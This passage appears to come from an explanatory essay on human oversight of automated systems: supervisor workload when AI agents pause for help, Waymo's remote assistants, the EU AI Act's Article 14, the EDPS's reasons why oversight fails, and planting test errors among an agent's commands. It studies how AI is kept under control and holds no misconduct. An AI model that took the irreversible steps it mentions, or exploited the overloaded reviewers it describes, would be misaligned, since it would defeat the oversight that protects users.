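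Until someone does that, the older research applies to only part of the problem. Speed and distance limit how long a driver has to respond, but a software designer can often give the person an hour. With that much time, switch costs hardly matter, as in a slow industrial process, and neither do most of the delays that are critical in a car. The person still needs time to understand the situation. The agent also has to pause before the harmful step, because stopping it afterwards does not recall a payment or restore deleted data.

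Pausing can also shift the time pressure from individual tasks to the supervisor's queue. Suppose someone supervises six agents, each agent stops for help every 30 minutes, and the supervisor needs four minutes to understand and fix each problem. The supervisor would spend 24 of every 30 minutes fixing problems. Eight agents would require 32 minutes, so the queue would grow all day, and the supervisor would have to hurry even though no single task was urgent. The company that He and colleagues studied had this kind of time shortage.

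### Helping a driverless car from a distance

Remote assistants for driverless cars come closer to a real takeover, since they have to make sense of a street they were not watching. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Nobody can follow 43 journeys at once, so an assistant probably knows little about a car before it needs help. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants advise the car but do not steer it, and only a special team for crashes and other incidents could move a stopped one. The assistants therefore skip the last of the five steps, regaining stable control, but they still have to understand the scene and give the right advice.

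How well remote helpers assist autonomous vehicles is unknown outside the companies that operate the vehicles. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators 14 questions, including how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often this happens.

Waymo's figures set a rough limit on how often its cars ask for help. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides in that time, or about 34 for each hour of an assistant's work. If a request took two minutes, which is a guess, an assistant could answer at most 30 an hour, so there would be less than one request per ride on average. These figures don't measure how often the advice is wrong.

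### What European law expects of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, the overseer must have access to information about the system's capabilities and limits, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop it or change what it does. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the context. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

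The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 sets no minimum time that the overseer must be given to respond, whereas the UN's car regulation sets ten seconds. It also doesn't set a share of errors that she must catch. It relies partly on her being aware that people tend to trust machines too much. This awareness may not help much, since Dissanayake's participants knew the automatic check was incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects.

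In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined why human oversight of AI systems fails. Some of the reasons it gives also apply to cars and aircraft. A system may not detect that a person needs to step in, and the person may lack the time, information or training to do so. The EDPS also warns that explanations can mislead. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations that came with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

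In other failures on the list, the overseer could have noticed and understood the problem but had no real freedom to act on it. The five explanations for takeover errors do not cover these cases, and more time or a clearer display would not have prevented them. In Poland, advisers at job centres could overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In an EU study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, people were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

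The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with Anthropic's 97%, this could mean that the police trusted the system blindly or that it is usually right, and the EDPS acknowledges both possibilities. The EDPS also cites the 737 MAX crashes as an example of relying too much on automation, but this is less convincing because those pilots were flying by hand.

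EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, having a second person check important decisions, and testing attention during the work itself. Airport security already tests screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. Employers could similarly test people who approve an AI agent's commands by planting errors among those commands. This would make errors more frequent, which helps people detect them, and would help employers estimate how many real errors their reviewers miss.
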